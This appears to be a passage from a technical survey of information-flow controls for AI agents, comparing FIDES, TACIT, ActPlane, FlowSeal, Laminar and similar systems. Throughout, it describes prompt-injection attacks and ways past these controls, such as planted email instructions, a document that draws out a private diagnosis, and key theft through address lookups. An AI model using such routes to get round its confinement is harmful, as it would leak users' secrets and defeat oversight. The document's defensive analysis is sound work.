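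Flume also offers some protection against an attacker who tries to steer a declassifier. An administrator can create a setlabel file that pairs a program with the right to remove a tag. The file can require a minimum integrity label of any process that starts the program, and it can limit which secrets the program handles. An agent that had read a stranger's web page would lack the required integrity tag, so it couldn't start the declassifier. This is a rough form of robust declassification for whole processes.

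### The right to lift a rule in ActPlane

ActPlane lets the author of a rule lift it, but protects rules inherited from above. An agent therefore can't clear a CONTRACT label that an administrator set up in advance. It can lift its own rules at any time, including when it is following an attacker's instructions.

This determines who may release data, but it gives the author little control over what is released. ActPlane doesn't examine text, so it can't remove the restriction from the signing date and keep it on the rest of the contract.

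Exceptions may be more useful than removing labels. None of the 607 policies that Zheng and colleagues generated cleared a label, but 214 used an `unless` condition to allow an action in certain circumstances. An administrator could use such a condition, for example, to allow a connection only after a program has asked the user and received approval. The label would stay in place for every other rule. The administrator would have to specify when the approval expires, because otherwise one approval would permit every later connection.

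### Releasing wrapped data in TACIT

TACIT's `reveal` method returns a secret's plain text only to code that holds an access token:

```
def reveal(using permission: CanAccess[T]): T
```

Odersky and colleagues suggest that a user with the right clearance could hold this `CanAccess` token, which the agent never receives. A reviewer can search for functions whose types require it. An apparent weakness is that the token depends on the content's type, T, and not on whose secret it is. A token for secret strings would seem to open both the contract and a medical record, unless the developer gave each its own type.

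A mistake in a library module marked `@assumeSafe` can also let secrets leave the wrapper without `reveal`. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache, which stores earlier results to avoid repeating work. If other code could read what the cache had stored about the contract, the text would escape without a token.

The trusted local model returns only wrapped text, but the compiler can't check the service that runs it. If the service reused text from one request when answering another, it could leak the contract. Odersky and colleagues leave it to the builders of the surrounding software to ensure that the service keeps nothing between requests.

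Like HiStar's `wrap`, the separate output channel deliberately releases the full text to a user who should already have permission to read it. If the user pastes the summary back into the conversation, they declassify it manually.

Odersky and colleagues estimate that the reusable part of this system, including the capability library, the wrapper and the link to the trusted model, is about 1,000 lines of Scala. That is about the size of `wikilaunch`, but agents with many different tasks can share this code.

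### Counting the bits in a FIDES answer

FIDES can release a small fact about hidden data without showing the planning model the text. The planning model asks the isolated model a question and fixes the form of the answer in advance, such as yes or no. The software then prevents the isolated model from producing anything else. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to look for a meeting request in three emails and add any meeting to the calendar:

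1. The agent stores the emails in a variable.
2. The isolated model answers yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planning model reads the answer.
4. If it is yes, the isolated model copies the meeting's details into a second variable.
5. The calendar tool receives the details, which the planning model never reads.

The sender of an email can affect the answer, so this is not robust in the strict sense. But a yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker very little room to give the planning model new instructions. The attacker can still invent the meeting and its details.

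An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits of information, so n such answers carry at most n log₂ k bits. The limit is 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer and about 3.32 bits for a choice from ten options. A sixteen-digit card number holds about 53.2 bits if every digit is random, so 54 yes-or-no answers or 16 ten-way answers could reveal it.

Each label in FIDES includes the type of the answer. Joining the labels of two yes-or-no answers gives the label of a single yes-or-no answer, so the labels don't track the total amount of information released. An administrator who is willing to release one bit at a time therefore also needs to limit the number of questions.

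Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the version they tested, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them. Their results therefore provide no evidence about how well this kind of release works.

### Asking the user to endorse data

Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues' improved version of FIDES, lets the agent ask the user to endorse data. Suppose an email lists ten jobs for the agent. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve each action. If the user endorses the email when the agent opens it, the software marks the email as trusted and the agent can do all ten jobs. When none of the later actions would need approval anyway, the agent can skip the question and accept the untrusted label.

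Prudentia reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9 through both endorsement and better planning. It also completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no human help was available. That gain must come from planning, because endorsement needs a person. On WASP, another set of prompt-injection tests, Prudentia needed no approvals, but the right sequence of actions in those tasks never depended on what the agent read.

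These figures include only approvals in tasks that the agent completed, with a user who is assumed to agree every time. They measure how often Prudentia interrupts people, but not how well people decide on its requests.

The best argument for human approval is that a person knows things that aren't in any policy, such as whether the sender mentioned the email on the phone. The usual objection is that people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Prudentia reduces the number of requests, but each answer then covers more jobs. If an attacker had added an eleventh job to the email, one careless click would authorise all eleven. Separate approvals would at least give the user a chance to notice the extra one.

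Endorsement can also release secrets. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because the decision to reveal private information depends heavily on the situation, and they prefer to ask about each action. But their policy lets the agent send data to anyone if it decides to do so in a trusted context. Endorsing an email keeps the context trusted, so an instruction planted in the email to send the contract to a stranger would pass the check. Costa and colleagues describe this kind of policy as a form of robust declassification, but it is robust only as long as nobody endorses an attacker's text.

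### A separate model as the checker

A short program can't detect when a paraphrase reveals the penalty clause, and a person can't read every message. A language model can do both reasonably well. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that such a model should not make its decision inside a conversation that an attacker can influence.

The first attacks targeted SPR, an existing defence that instructs the agent's model to check identities and obtain consent whenever someone requests information. In one scenario, Jane's agent has Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants to learn it. Emily shares a document with a blank section for Jane's professional notes, and the agent fills it in. Because Emily never asks for the diagnosis, the model treats this as ordinary teamwork and doesn't start the consent check. The new attacks leaked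 between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for attacks that SPR's own search produced.

In the FlowSeal system, ordinary software decides when a check is necessary. It labels sensitive records by owner and intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. If a call might release a protected record, the software gives the record and the proposed text to a separate model, which doesn't see the conversation. The agent's model can't skip this step, no matter how an attacker describes the task.

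With FlowSeal, between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked across eight attacks. It scored 72.4% for usefulness on harmless tasks, while the best of five other defences scored 75.9%. In a test with live Gmail and Notion services, leakage from one attack was 34.7% under another defence and zero under FlowSeal.

This is a clear improvement on leaving the decision to the agent's model, but the checker can still be wrong. Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can flow to a less restricted place only through the controlled release step. They can't prove that the checker judges each text correctly, so Christodorescu and colleagues' objection to a guard that blocks 99% of bad requests applies here too.

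The checker also has to read the agent's outgoing text, which an attacker may have influenced. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, partly because newer models resist it better. This is a serious omission for an agent that reads strangers' web pages.

### Auditing a declassifier at each layer

Operating-system labels make it easy to find which programs can release the contract, because each one must have the right to remove the contract's tag. In the wiki, a reviewer could concentrate on one small program instead of inspecting 60 permission checks. But Flume gives the right to a whole process, so all the code in that process has to be correct. Krohn and colleagues acknowledge that Jif, a version of Java with information-flow labels, can limit the right to a single function.

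A language can therefore make the declassifier smaller. A developer using TACIT could write a function of a few lines that takes the wrapped contract and returns a value of type `Date`. Only this function would need the access token, and its return type would limit how much a mistake could release. If the type allowed only the roughly 36,500 dates in a century, even a faulty function could release no more than about 15 bits per call. A separate process could also send only a date, but the kernel wouldn't check the format, so the developer would have to make sure the process sent nothing else.

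The code that the short function depends on reduces this advantage. The function is safe only if the compiler, the runtime and every relevant `@assumeSafe` module are correct, and a reviewer can't ignore one of those modules just because it never calls `reveal`. If the kernel is sound, the reviewer can ignore any program that has no right to remove the tag, whatever language it is written in.

Neither layer makes it much easier to decide whether free text is safe to release. If the user wants to publish a summary of the contract without its commercial terms, a person or a model has to read the summary. Developers can avoid many such decisions by having agents send dates, numbers or choices from a list instead of free text, and by showing free text only to people who are already allowed to read the source. When an agent has to send free text to anyone else, the user should approve the exact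 words and the recipient, perhaps with a checker like FlowSeal's to point out likely leaks.

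## What adoption has cost so far

In 2011, five years after the first HiStar paper, Zeldovich and colleagues still called the system a prototype. It ran on four processor families, and most GNU software, including the bash shell and the gcc compiler, ran on it without changes. The main exception was OpenSSH, a remote login program, which needed small changes.

HiStar lacked some features that Unix users expect. It had no access control lists, which name the individual people who may use a file. Changing a file's permissions made a copy of the file and cut off any program that had it open. HiStar also didn't record when somebody last read a file. Reading a file would update such a record, so a program that had read a secret could signal it to anyone who could see the record by choosing which files to read. Zeldovich and colleagues thought such records conflicted with information-flow control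 in many situations, so more engineering would not have fully restored them.

Flume runs on Linux, but developers still have to adapt each application whose data they want to separate. For the wiki, Krohn and colleagues added or changed code equal to about 2% of the original program, and the adapted version ran roughly 30% to 40% slower. That is reasonable for one wiki, but an organisation with hundreds of applications would have to repeat the work for each, and whoever did it would need to understand both the application and the labels.

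Programming languages with labels had similar problems. Researchers used Jif, the labelled version of Java, to build web applications and a cryptographic poker game. But Jif relies on the operating system for storage and administration, so its labels can't control what other programs do with a file.

In *Security and the Average Programmer* (2014), Giffin, Heule and colleagues named "limited adoption by non-experts" as a historical weakness of systems that let ordinary programs create labels. Some of them had worked on HiStar and LIO. The group had more success with Hails, a framework for building websites, which novices had tried and developers had used for production sites. They called Hails one of the largest real-world examples of the approach, which suggests how little the other systems had spread.

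### Labels that reached commercial products

Companies sold operating systems with secrecy labels, including Trusted Solaris and Trusted IRIX. Watson (2013), in *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility*, attributes the difficulties of such systems to poor usability, performance and maintainability, and perhaps most of all to a lack of demand. Maintenance was hard because vendors had changed the kernel directly, and each new version of the ordinary operating system could conflict with their changes. ActPlane avoids much of this problem by loading its checks into an ordinary Linux kernel.

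FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, introduced a framework in 2003 that lets vendors add access rules as separate modules. Watson's list of these modules gives some idea of which labels companies wanted. At least one vendor shipped Biba's integrity labels in a product. Apple shipped two modules with fixed integrity labels and a quarantine module that marks downloaded files. Watson put a question mark next to FreeBSD's modules for confidentiality labels and floating integrity labels, so it is unclear whether any vendor shipped them. Fixed integrity labels are easier to use because they protect files from tampering and don't change as a program runs.

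SELinux, the best-known system of this kind on Linux, labels processes and files and checks each access against a central policy. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USEC*, report that many companies turn it off because it is hard to configure and breaks other software. A vendor that wants to protect the data and logs of its own security program has to invent labels for the program, its data and its logs, attach them to the right paths on every version of Linux, and write rules connecting them to the existing labels. If a later version moves one directory, the rules may stop working. On one Linux distribution, the SELinux policy had 320 modules and 5,428 rules for labelling files. Jiang and colleagues also describe a Dell storage program that would not start until the administrator disabled SELinux or set it only to report violations.

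Jiang and colleagues built a competing system, so they have a reason to stress SELinux's faults, but they took most of the failures they cite from other companies' documentation. They criticize SELinux's ordinary rules. Its multilevel mode adds secrecy levels to those rules, so administrators who use that mode have at least as much to configure.

Their own system, USEC, ran on more than 8 million company computers by early 2025. It spread partly because it protects only the few resources that a vendor lists as needing strong protection. USEC controls who may open the contract but doesn't track the text afterwards. Its success therefore shows that companies will accept new checks in the kernel, but it doesn't show whether they will accept labels that spread with data.

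### FIDES in Microsoft's tools

Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a software package for building agents. In documentation from around June 2026, Microsoft described the feature as experimental and available only in Python, with a version for its .NET platform still to come. Developers have to turn it on and label their own tools. For the contract task, part of that work might look like this:

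```
@tool
async def read_contract() -> list[Content]:
    return [Content.from_text(
        load("contract.txt"),
        additional_properties={"security_label": {
            "integrity": "trusted",
            "confidentiality": "private"}})]

@tool(additional_properties={
    "max_allowed_confidentiality": "public"})
async def post(channel: str, text: str) -> dict: ...
```

The first function marks the contract's text as trusted and private. The second lets the agent post only while its context is public. Once the agent has read the contract, the software will block the notice or prompt the user to approve it.

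Costa and colleagues' original design could avoid this by hiding the contract in a variable. Microsoft's version automatically hides only untrusted data, so the text of a trusted contract enters the model's context and restricts the rest of the run. *Information-flow control*, a post by the Microsoft project's researchers and engineers, describes hiding confidential data as a future step.

Forgetting a label could cause a worse problem. By default, the framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public, which Microsoft calls secure by default. Assuming the output is untrusted is safe, but assuming it is public can expose secrets. If the developer forgets to label `read_contract`, the contract counts as public, and the limit on `post` won't stop the agent from publishing it. Developers can choose a stricter default, and should if secrecy is their main concern.

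Microsoft recommends a trial period in which the software tracks labels without blocking anything, so that developers can see what it would have blocked. They can turn on enforcement once false alarms are few enough. Microsoft also acknowledges that one untrusted message can restrict the rest of a run, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for the same kind of labels. Users have to switch it on, and it covers only some of the tools on GitHub's server. That server can label files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This saves users a lot of labelling, but if an outsider got an instruction into a private repository, the agent would treat it as trusted.

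For other companies' tools, Microsoft offers a gateway. For each tool, somebody has to:

1. describe the structure of its results
2. write a Python function that passes labels from the inputs to the results
3. write a policy or choose a built-in one

One example policy for posting to a Teams channel checks the channel's members and requires the user's approval if any of them isn't allowed to read the text. It skips this check when the agent's context is trusted, so, like Kolluri and colleagues' policy, it is weak against honest mistakes. Microsoft also suggests guessing cautious labels from descriptions that many tools already carry, such as whether a tool only reads data. This would take much less work, but the labels would depend on how accurately developers had described their tools.

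### What coding agents use today

Coding agents more often rely on sandboxes without labels. Odersky and colleagues note that Claude Code and OpenCode both run code in a sandbox, and Zheng and colleagues write that developers increasingly use kernel features such as seccomp and Landlock for sandboxing. A sandbox needs only a list of permitted files, addresses and operations. Nobody has to decide how secret each file is or who may release its contents, which probably explains much of the appeal of sandboxes.

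Labels and capture checking are at an earlier stage. Microsoft describes its work on labels as prototypes and reports no results from production use. Zheng et al. and Odersky et al. report only tests, and Scala's capture checking is still experimental. A company therefore can't learn from these accounts how much staff time the systems take after the first few months, or how often users turn them off.

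### Turning a project's instructions into rules

ActPlane shifts much of the work of writing rules from people to agents. To find out what the rules would have to cover, Zheng and colleagues collected instruction files from 64 popular public code repositories in May 2026. They divided the 84 files into 2,116 statements and classed 1,361 of these as policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The policies fell into four groups:

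- 17% concern only the agent's reasoning or style, such as explaining a change before making it.
- 38% concern the contents of files, such as preferring one programming construct to another.
- 29% concern a single action, such as never sending code directly to the project's main branch.
- 16% involve several events, such as running the tests before committing code, or keeping data from a file of passwords off the network.

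The last three groups, 83% of the policies, concern behaviour that the system can observe. But ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents, so it can enforce only the last two groups, which contain 607 policies (45%). Software that checks code for errors and style is better suited to the policies about file contents.

Writing a rule usually requires knowledge of the project. Only 26.4% of the observable policies specify every command and path they refer to. Among the policies that involve several events, 95% omit some detail, such as which command runs the tests. This is a good argument for letting the agent write rules, since a fixed set could cover only a small part of what projects require. However, Zheng and colleagues favoured repositories for AI-agent projects, and a law firm's rules about confidential documents might be different.

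An agent using GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, then translated all 607 policies into ActPlane's rule language. It read each policy along with the project's files and a guide to the language, and could retry once if the compiler found an error. Every policy produced rules that compiled, and only two needed the retry. The work took 34 minutes and cost about $17 in total, or 2.8 cents per policy. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a software engineer would cost about $11 per rule.

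A rule that compiles can still be wrong, because the compiler checks its form but can't determine whether it names the right test command or covers every copy of the contract. Two AI agents cross-checked the translations, and people reviewed 100 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rules for Zheng and colleagues' test on recorded coding sessions, in which 17 of ActPlane's 18 wrongful interventions came from rules that were too broad. The $11 comparison also leaves out the cost of reviewing each rule, which will probably exceed the 3 cents it costs to write one.

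ActPlane may partly make up for this by helping agents do better work. Zheng and colleagues tried it on OctoBench, which measures how well coding agents follow instructions from users and project files when working on real software. Compared with no enforcement, ActPlane raised the score for carrying out the user's request by 9.9 points and the score for writing and testing code by 9.7. The score for obeying rules rose by only 2.8 points, a surprisingly small gain for a system meant to enforce them. The test used just 21 of the benchmark's 217 tasks, chosen because they contained rules that ActPlane could enforce, so it is weak evidence about ordinary work. During those tasks, an agent submitted 110 changes to the rules, and each round of changes takes extra model time.

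### How much ActPlane slows the machine

Zheng and colleagues measured how much ActPlane slowed two workloads. One replayed 68 tool actions from an agent's work. The other built the Linux kernel from source, which starts many processes and opens many files. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the replay time and 6.5% to the build time. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. This is a fairly demanding test, since the repository with the most policies in the survey had 66.

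Single operations slowed down much more than the whole workload. With 100 rules, ActPlane increased the time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds, or about 23 times, and the time to start a program from 248 to 317 microseconds. Jiang and colleagues cite a much smaller increase in the time to open a file, up to 87%, as a reason for avoiding SELinux. Yet the whole workload slowed by only a few percent, because programs spend most of their time on other things. An agent also waits between 2 and 10 seconds for each response from its model, so slowdowns of single operations are a poor guide to what a user would notice.

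No rule took effect during these speed tests, so they leave out what is probably the largest delay, which occurs when a rule wrongly blocks an action and the agent has to read the explanation and try something else. One extra 2-second model response takes as much time as the kernel checks add to more than 150,000 file openings. For most agents, reducing false alarms would save more time than speeding up those checks.

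### What TACIT costs to build and use

TACIT requires more work from the people who build an agent. Every agent can use the same shared library of about 1,000 lines, but each new area of work needs a typed interface to its tools. Odersky and colleagues' interfaces for an airline and a shop were a few hundred lines each, about as long as the tool descriptions they replaced. Only the shared library requires expertise in capture checking, and an agent could draft the interfaces from existing descriptions.

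As with ActPlane's rules, a model can now do most of the writing that discouraged earlier users, but a person should still check each draft for missing capabilities and make sure that it protects the right things.

Odersky and colleagues used two benchmarks to test whether writing Scala makes agents less useful. In τ²-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and handles requests such as cancelling a flight or returning an order. The score is the share of tasks the agent solves, averaged here over ten runs. In SWE-bench Lite, an agent has to change code to fix 300 real software problems from GitHub.

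| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

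TACIT scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher on τ²-bench. On SWE-bench Lite, it solved five fewer problems out of 300, which could easily be chance. Odersky and colleagues suggest that general coding relies more on shell commands, which are awkward to write through TACIT's interface.

They credit the gains to clearer data types and helpful compiler error messages. That is plausible, but their agents also switched from making separate tool calls to writing whole programs, which may help in any language. A comparison with ordinary code, without capture checking, would have separated the two effects.

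The customer-service tools also return ordinary records, not wrapped secrets, so these scores measure any loss of performance from writing Scala, but not from planning without seeing the data. TACIT's shortfall against CaMeL with o4-mini on AgentDojo is more relevant to the loss from planning without seeing the data, because TACIT wrapped outside text in that test.

Compiler errors added little overhead on τ²-bench. Between 0.32% and 7.93% of the agents' code snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and those snippets needed between 1.06 and 1.39 retries on average. Compiling usually takes less than a second, so most of the overhead of an error is the extra model response. Retry rates may be higher for less familiar kinds of code or weaker models, as LACUNA's trouble with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite suggests.

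All the models in the table are old by the standards of December 2026. The gpt-oss-120b model dates from August 2025, DeepSeek V3.2 from December 2025 and MiniMax M2.5 from early 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in Scala, but they would also be better at ordinary tool calls, so the difference between the two methods could move in either direction.

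## Dividing the work between layers when an agent uses many tools

No single layer can check everything an agent does when it calls typed functions, runs shell commands and uses other companies' online services. Researchers who build language-level checks accept this. Odersky and colleagues recommend a sandbox beneath TACIT where security is critical, and Zhou and colleagues say their approach complements operating-system defences.

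Zhou and colleagues point out that an operating-system sandbox usually confines a process to a fixed set of directories. In ELBA, the right to use a directory is an ordinary value, so an agent can narrow it to one file and pass only the narrowed right to a sub-agent. Such a value can also stand for something the operating system has no abstraction for, such as all the files on one Git branch.

They also argue that an agent working inside a programming language doesn't need to start a separate interpreter to calculate something. That is true of calculations, but the test script in step 3 of the example task already exists, and only the operating system can track it.

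Layers can complement each other by setting independent limits or by sharing labels. A sandbox under TACIT limits access to files and network addresses, but it has no information about which text is secret. Layers that shared labels could do more, because one could keep restricting the contract where the other stops. Sharing labels is much harder to implement, though, because the layers attach them to different things.

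### Which layer suits which tool

| Kind of tool | Where software can enforce a rule on data flows | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Function with a typed interface | In the compiler, or in software that labels values at run time | The compiler or interpreter, and the code behind the interface |
| Shell command or compiled program | In the operating system | The kernel, and whoever labelled the files |
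| Remote service | At the point where a request leaves the machine | The service, for everything it does after delivery |
| Another agent | In the software that carries messages between the agents | The software that confines the receiving agent |

A typed interface around a shell command doesn't make the command safe. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much work it takes to make even Git safe. Git's settings can make it run other programs, so a model that chooses Git's arguments may indirectly choose which code runs. Zhang's system, also called Agent libOS, instead offers specific Git operations, restricts them to one repository, and turns off hooks, editors and other features that start outside programs. It can then compare the labels on the data with the destination of a push, so permission to use the repository is not enough to push a secret. But if the agent may also run an interpreter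 such as Python, it can start Git from there and avoid all these checks.

For a remote service, an ordinary kernel rule can control the address and little else. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that can also check the method, host and path of a web request. For encrypted requests, this works only if the confined program trusts a certificate that the sandbox supplies. Agent libOS keeps a list of destinations, including model providers, and the highest sensitivity of data that each may receive. By default, an unlisted destination can receive only data of normal sensitivity.

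Agents that work together need limits on both actions and data. In TACIT, an agent can give a sub-agent some of its own capabilities, and the compiler rejects any code that uses capabilities the sub-agent wasn't given. Odersky and colleagues leave a full test of this to later work. Agent libOS keeps labels on messages between agents and delivers a message only if the receiving agent may accept data with those labels. An agent on somebody else's computer is in effect a remote service, because only the software on that computer can enforce a label that arrives with a message.

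### Following a summary out of a program and back

Suppose an agent using TACIT wants to run its summary of the contract through `termcheck`, a compiled program that checks legal terms and writes a report. ActPlane is running on the same machine, with a CONTRACT label on the contract and a rule that keeps anything with that label off the network. A simplified version of the agent's program might look like this:

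```
1  val contract = readClassified("/work/private/contract.txt")
2  val summary  = chat("Summarise this", contract)
3  writeClassified("/work/private/summary.txt", summary)
4  exec("termcheck", "/work/private/summary.txt", "/work/report.txt")
5  val report   = read("/work/report.txt")
```

Line 2 uses the trusted local model, so the summary has the type `Classified[String]`. Line 3 writes the summary to a file. Files have no Scala type, so TACIT uses the file's location. The administrator has listed `/work/private` as secret, so the library wraps anything it reads from there. For the kernel to protect the summary too, the file needs a kernel label. If the administrator gives the whole directory one label, the kernel will treat the contract and a medical record there alike.

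The kernel's label causes a bigger problem, starting at line 1. The Scala session is a single process, so reading the contract gives the whole session the CONTRACT label. ActPlane would then stop the session from opening a connection to post the notice, even though the compiler has established that the notice contains nothing from the contract. The administrator could exempt the session from the network rule, but then only TACIT would prevent the session from leaking the contract. The exemption would also have to end at line 4, or `termcheck` could use it.

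Line 4 suits the kernel well. `termcheck` has the CONTRACT label by the time it has read the summary, and the report gets the label when `termcheck` writes it. If `termcheck` tries to connect to an outside server, the kernel can block the connection.

The label disappears at line 5. TACIT's library returns an ordinary `String` because the report is outside the secret directory, even though the kernel has marked the file. If `termcheck` copied a sentence of the contract into its report, the agent can print that sentence and so send it to the hosted model.

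The library could get the file's label from the kernel before reading it, but the compiler chose the type `String` before the report existed. The simplest fix would be for the library to reject attempts to read a labelled file as plain text, as it already rejects paths outside the permitted directory. It could instead wrap the output of every outside program, but then the agent could not read the results of an ordinary test run. A more flexible solution is a type whose label the program determines at run time, like LIO's `Labeled`.

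Even a correct translation makes the label coarser. If the report contains only `termcheck`'s count of three errors, it still gets the same secrecy label as the contract, because the kernel can't check how `termcheck` computed the number.

### How Laminar joined the two kinds of label

*Laminar* solved much of this problem in 2009 by using one set of labels for both files and objects in a program's memory. Porter, Bond and colleagues later noted in *Practical Fine-Grained Information Flow Control Using Laminar* that operating-system labels alone were either inefficient or imprecise at following data inside a program.

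Laminar consists of a modified Java virtual machine, which runs compiled Java programs, and a security module for Linux. Programmers put any code that handles labelled data inside a security region. In simplified form, with `c` as the contract's secrecy tag, the example might look like this:

```
secure (secrecy = {c}) {
    text    = read("contract.txt");
    summary = shorten(text);
    write("summary.txt", summary);
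} catch (...) { }

post("public-channel", notice);
```

The virtual machine and the kernel divide the work as follows:

1. When a thread enters the region, the virtual machine checks that it has the right to take on the tag `c`.
2. The virtual machine gives the thread the label {c} in the kernel, so that the kernel can check the thread's use of files and connections. It skips this step if the region makes no system calls.
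3. Inside the region, the virtual machine checks each read and write of a labelled object.
4. When the region ends, the virtual machine restores the thread's earlier label, which here is empty.

Under the usual rules, the last step would require the right to declassify the contract. Laminar allows it without that right because code outside a region can't use labelled objects, so the thread loses access to the contract's text when it leaves the region. One trusted thread in the virtual machine removes the label. The kernel lets it do this only for threads in the same program, so a bug in the trusted thread can't remove labels from other programs.

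The program can therefore read the contract and later post the notice without a permanent exemption from the kernel's rules. Laminar also prevents the loss at line 5 of the TACIT example. Outside a region, a thread has an empty label, so the kernel blocks it from reading a confidential report. The programmer has to put the read inside a region marked `c`, where the virtual machine can protect the result.

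This precision doesn't extend to `termcheck` itself. It doesn't run on the trusted virtual machine, so all its threads must have the same label, as in Flume. Like HiStar and Flume, Laminar requires programs to change their labels explicitly, so the program that starts `termcheck` would have to make sure it has the right label before it opens the summary.

Code outside a region also can't tell which branch ran inside it, because the virtual machine suppresses any exception the region doesn't handle, and execution must continue at the statement after the region. This blocks implicit flows much as TACIT's treatment of exceptions does. But a region that loops forever when the contract contains a penalty clause still reveals that the clause is there, and Laminar doesn't prevent leaks through timing.

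Laminar's developers added labels to four existing applications by changing less than 10% of the code. The labels slowed the programs by 1% to 56%, depending partly on how much time each program spent on labelled data, since most of the checks happen inside regions. A 56% slowdown would be serious for a busy server but would matter less for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

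Laminar can drop the thread's label because it controls every object in the program's memory, but it doesn't control a model's conversation. If code inside a region sends the contract to a model, and code outside continues the same conversation, the contract is still in the model's context. An agent would therefore need to give the conversation its own label, as in LLMbda, or have the region start a new conversation and discard it at the end.

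### Newer systems that combine checks

Agent libOS tracks labels on data as it moves between an agent's files, memories, tools and messages, but only where the data passes through Agent libOS's own software. When it combines data, it joins the labels and keeps references to the exact versions of the sources.

In the `termcheck` example, Agent libOS would treat the shell as a destination. The administrator could clear the shell to receive confidential text, or require a person to approve each release. An approval covers one exact piece of text, one destination and one use, and it doesn't change the source's label. Agent libOS also labels the result that `termcheck` returns.

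It can't follow what happens in between. An authorised program runs with the user's ordinary rights, so `termcheck` could open a second secret file or send the summary to a server. Zhang acknowledges that Agent libOS is not a kernel sandbox and advises running such programs in a container or virtual machine if they need stronger isolation.

In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS carried out all 119 effects that the tasks permitted and no unauthorised ones. A simple wrapper that asks for confirmation let through 20 unauthorised effects out of 64. Zhang also tested versions of Agent libOS without approval checks, without separate memory for each process and without limits on what child processes inherit. All of these versions kept the labels, so the results don't show how much the labels contribute.

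AgentKernel, by Zou and colleagues, adds the kernel check that Agent libOS lacks. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel computes a list of permitted files, network addresses and address lookups from the agent's permissions, the tool's declared needs and the labels on the data. It loads the list into the kernel with eBPF and applies it to every process the tool starts. Restricting address lookups matters because the attack on Claude Code used them to send out secret keys.

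When several policies apply, AgentKernel permits only what all of them allow:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx.

When building the agent, its developer declares S_dev, the most the agent may ever do. The organisation running the agent grants S_ops, and AgentKernel computes S_ctx from the current situation. If `termcheck` normally downloads updates but is about to read the confidential summary, AgentKernel could leave the network out of S_ctx.

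This translates a label into a list of permissions, but the list doesn't stay attached to the data. If it lets `termcheck` write to a shared directory, `termcheck` could put part of the contract where another tool with network access can read it. The secrecy label can also be lost when `termcheck` returns text to the agent. AgentKernel tags incoming text with its origin, the time, a trust level and any warnings, but these tags don't record that `termcheck` read a secret, so AgentKernel seems to need another rule to restore the label.

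Zou and colleagues accept that a wrong label can produce a list that permits too much. They support the design with a security argument rather than measurements. They state that no process can make a system call outside its list, but they also say the system pauses a process that breaks the rules. This detail needs a test, because a pause protects the contract only if it comes before the forbidden call takes effect.

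Sandlock doesn't label data. It runs each stage of a job in its own sandbox and connects the stages with pipes. In Wang and Zheng's example, one stage reads a secret file and pipes it to a second stage that converts the text to uppercase. The second stage can't open the secret file, but it receives the entire contents through the pipe. If it also had network access, it could send them anywhere.

A user could still protect the contract by giving it to a stage with no network access and connecting that stage only to others without it. A separate stage would fetch the web page and post the notice. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that the author of a pipeline has to choose a safe split. Sandlock separates stages reliably if the split is right, but it can't detect when someone has connected two stages that should be kept apart.

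Sandlock's main advantage is speed. It adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's start time, while a simple command on the same machine took about 44 times as long in Docker, a widely used container system. At that speed, an agent could use a new sandbox for almost every command. The surrounding software can also tighten a sandbox while it runs, for example by removing network access once setup has finished. Wang and Zheng ran ten basic checks of Sandlock's file, network and resource limits, and all ten behaved as expected.

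### The cost of two policy systems

One objection to combining layers is that it adds to the trusted base. If TACIT's users add ActPlane, they also have to trust its kernel tracker and rules, and any code that translates labels between the two systems.

The two policies can also disagree. In the `termcheck` example, the kernel would block a harmless notice that TACIT allows, while TACIT would treat a report as plain text even though the kernel treats it as confidential. An administrator would have to work out each time which system was right. People who see too many contradictory refusals may turn one system off, as many companies have done with SELinux.

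How much the extra trust matters depends on how the layers are connected. If both must approve an action, a mistake in one layer can't allow an action that the other correctly refuses. The extra code then makes wrongful refusals more likely, but it shouldn't make leaks more likely unless it introduces a flaw into the kernel. TACIT's users already trust the kernel to keep other programs out of the Scala session's memory.

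This reply doesn't work for Laminar, where the kernel relies on the virtual machine to decide when a thread can safely lose its label. If a bug in the virtual machine leaves the contract's text accessible outside a region, the program can post it, and the kernel will allow the post because the thread's label is empty. Laminar is more precise than two independent layers, which would have blocked the harmless notice as well as this post, but its kernel's guarantee depends on the virtual machine.

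Using the same labels in both layers reduces conflicts between them. Laminar gives files and program objects tags from a single set, so nobody has to keep two lists consistent. AgentKernel permits only what every policy allows, which settles conflicts safely but can't correct a label that is wrong in every policy.

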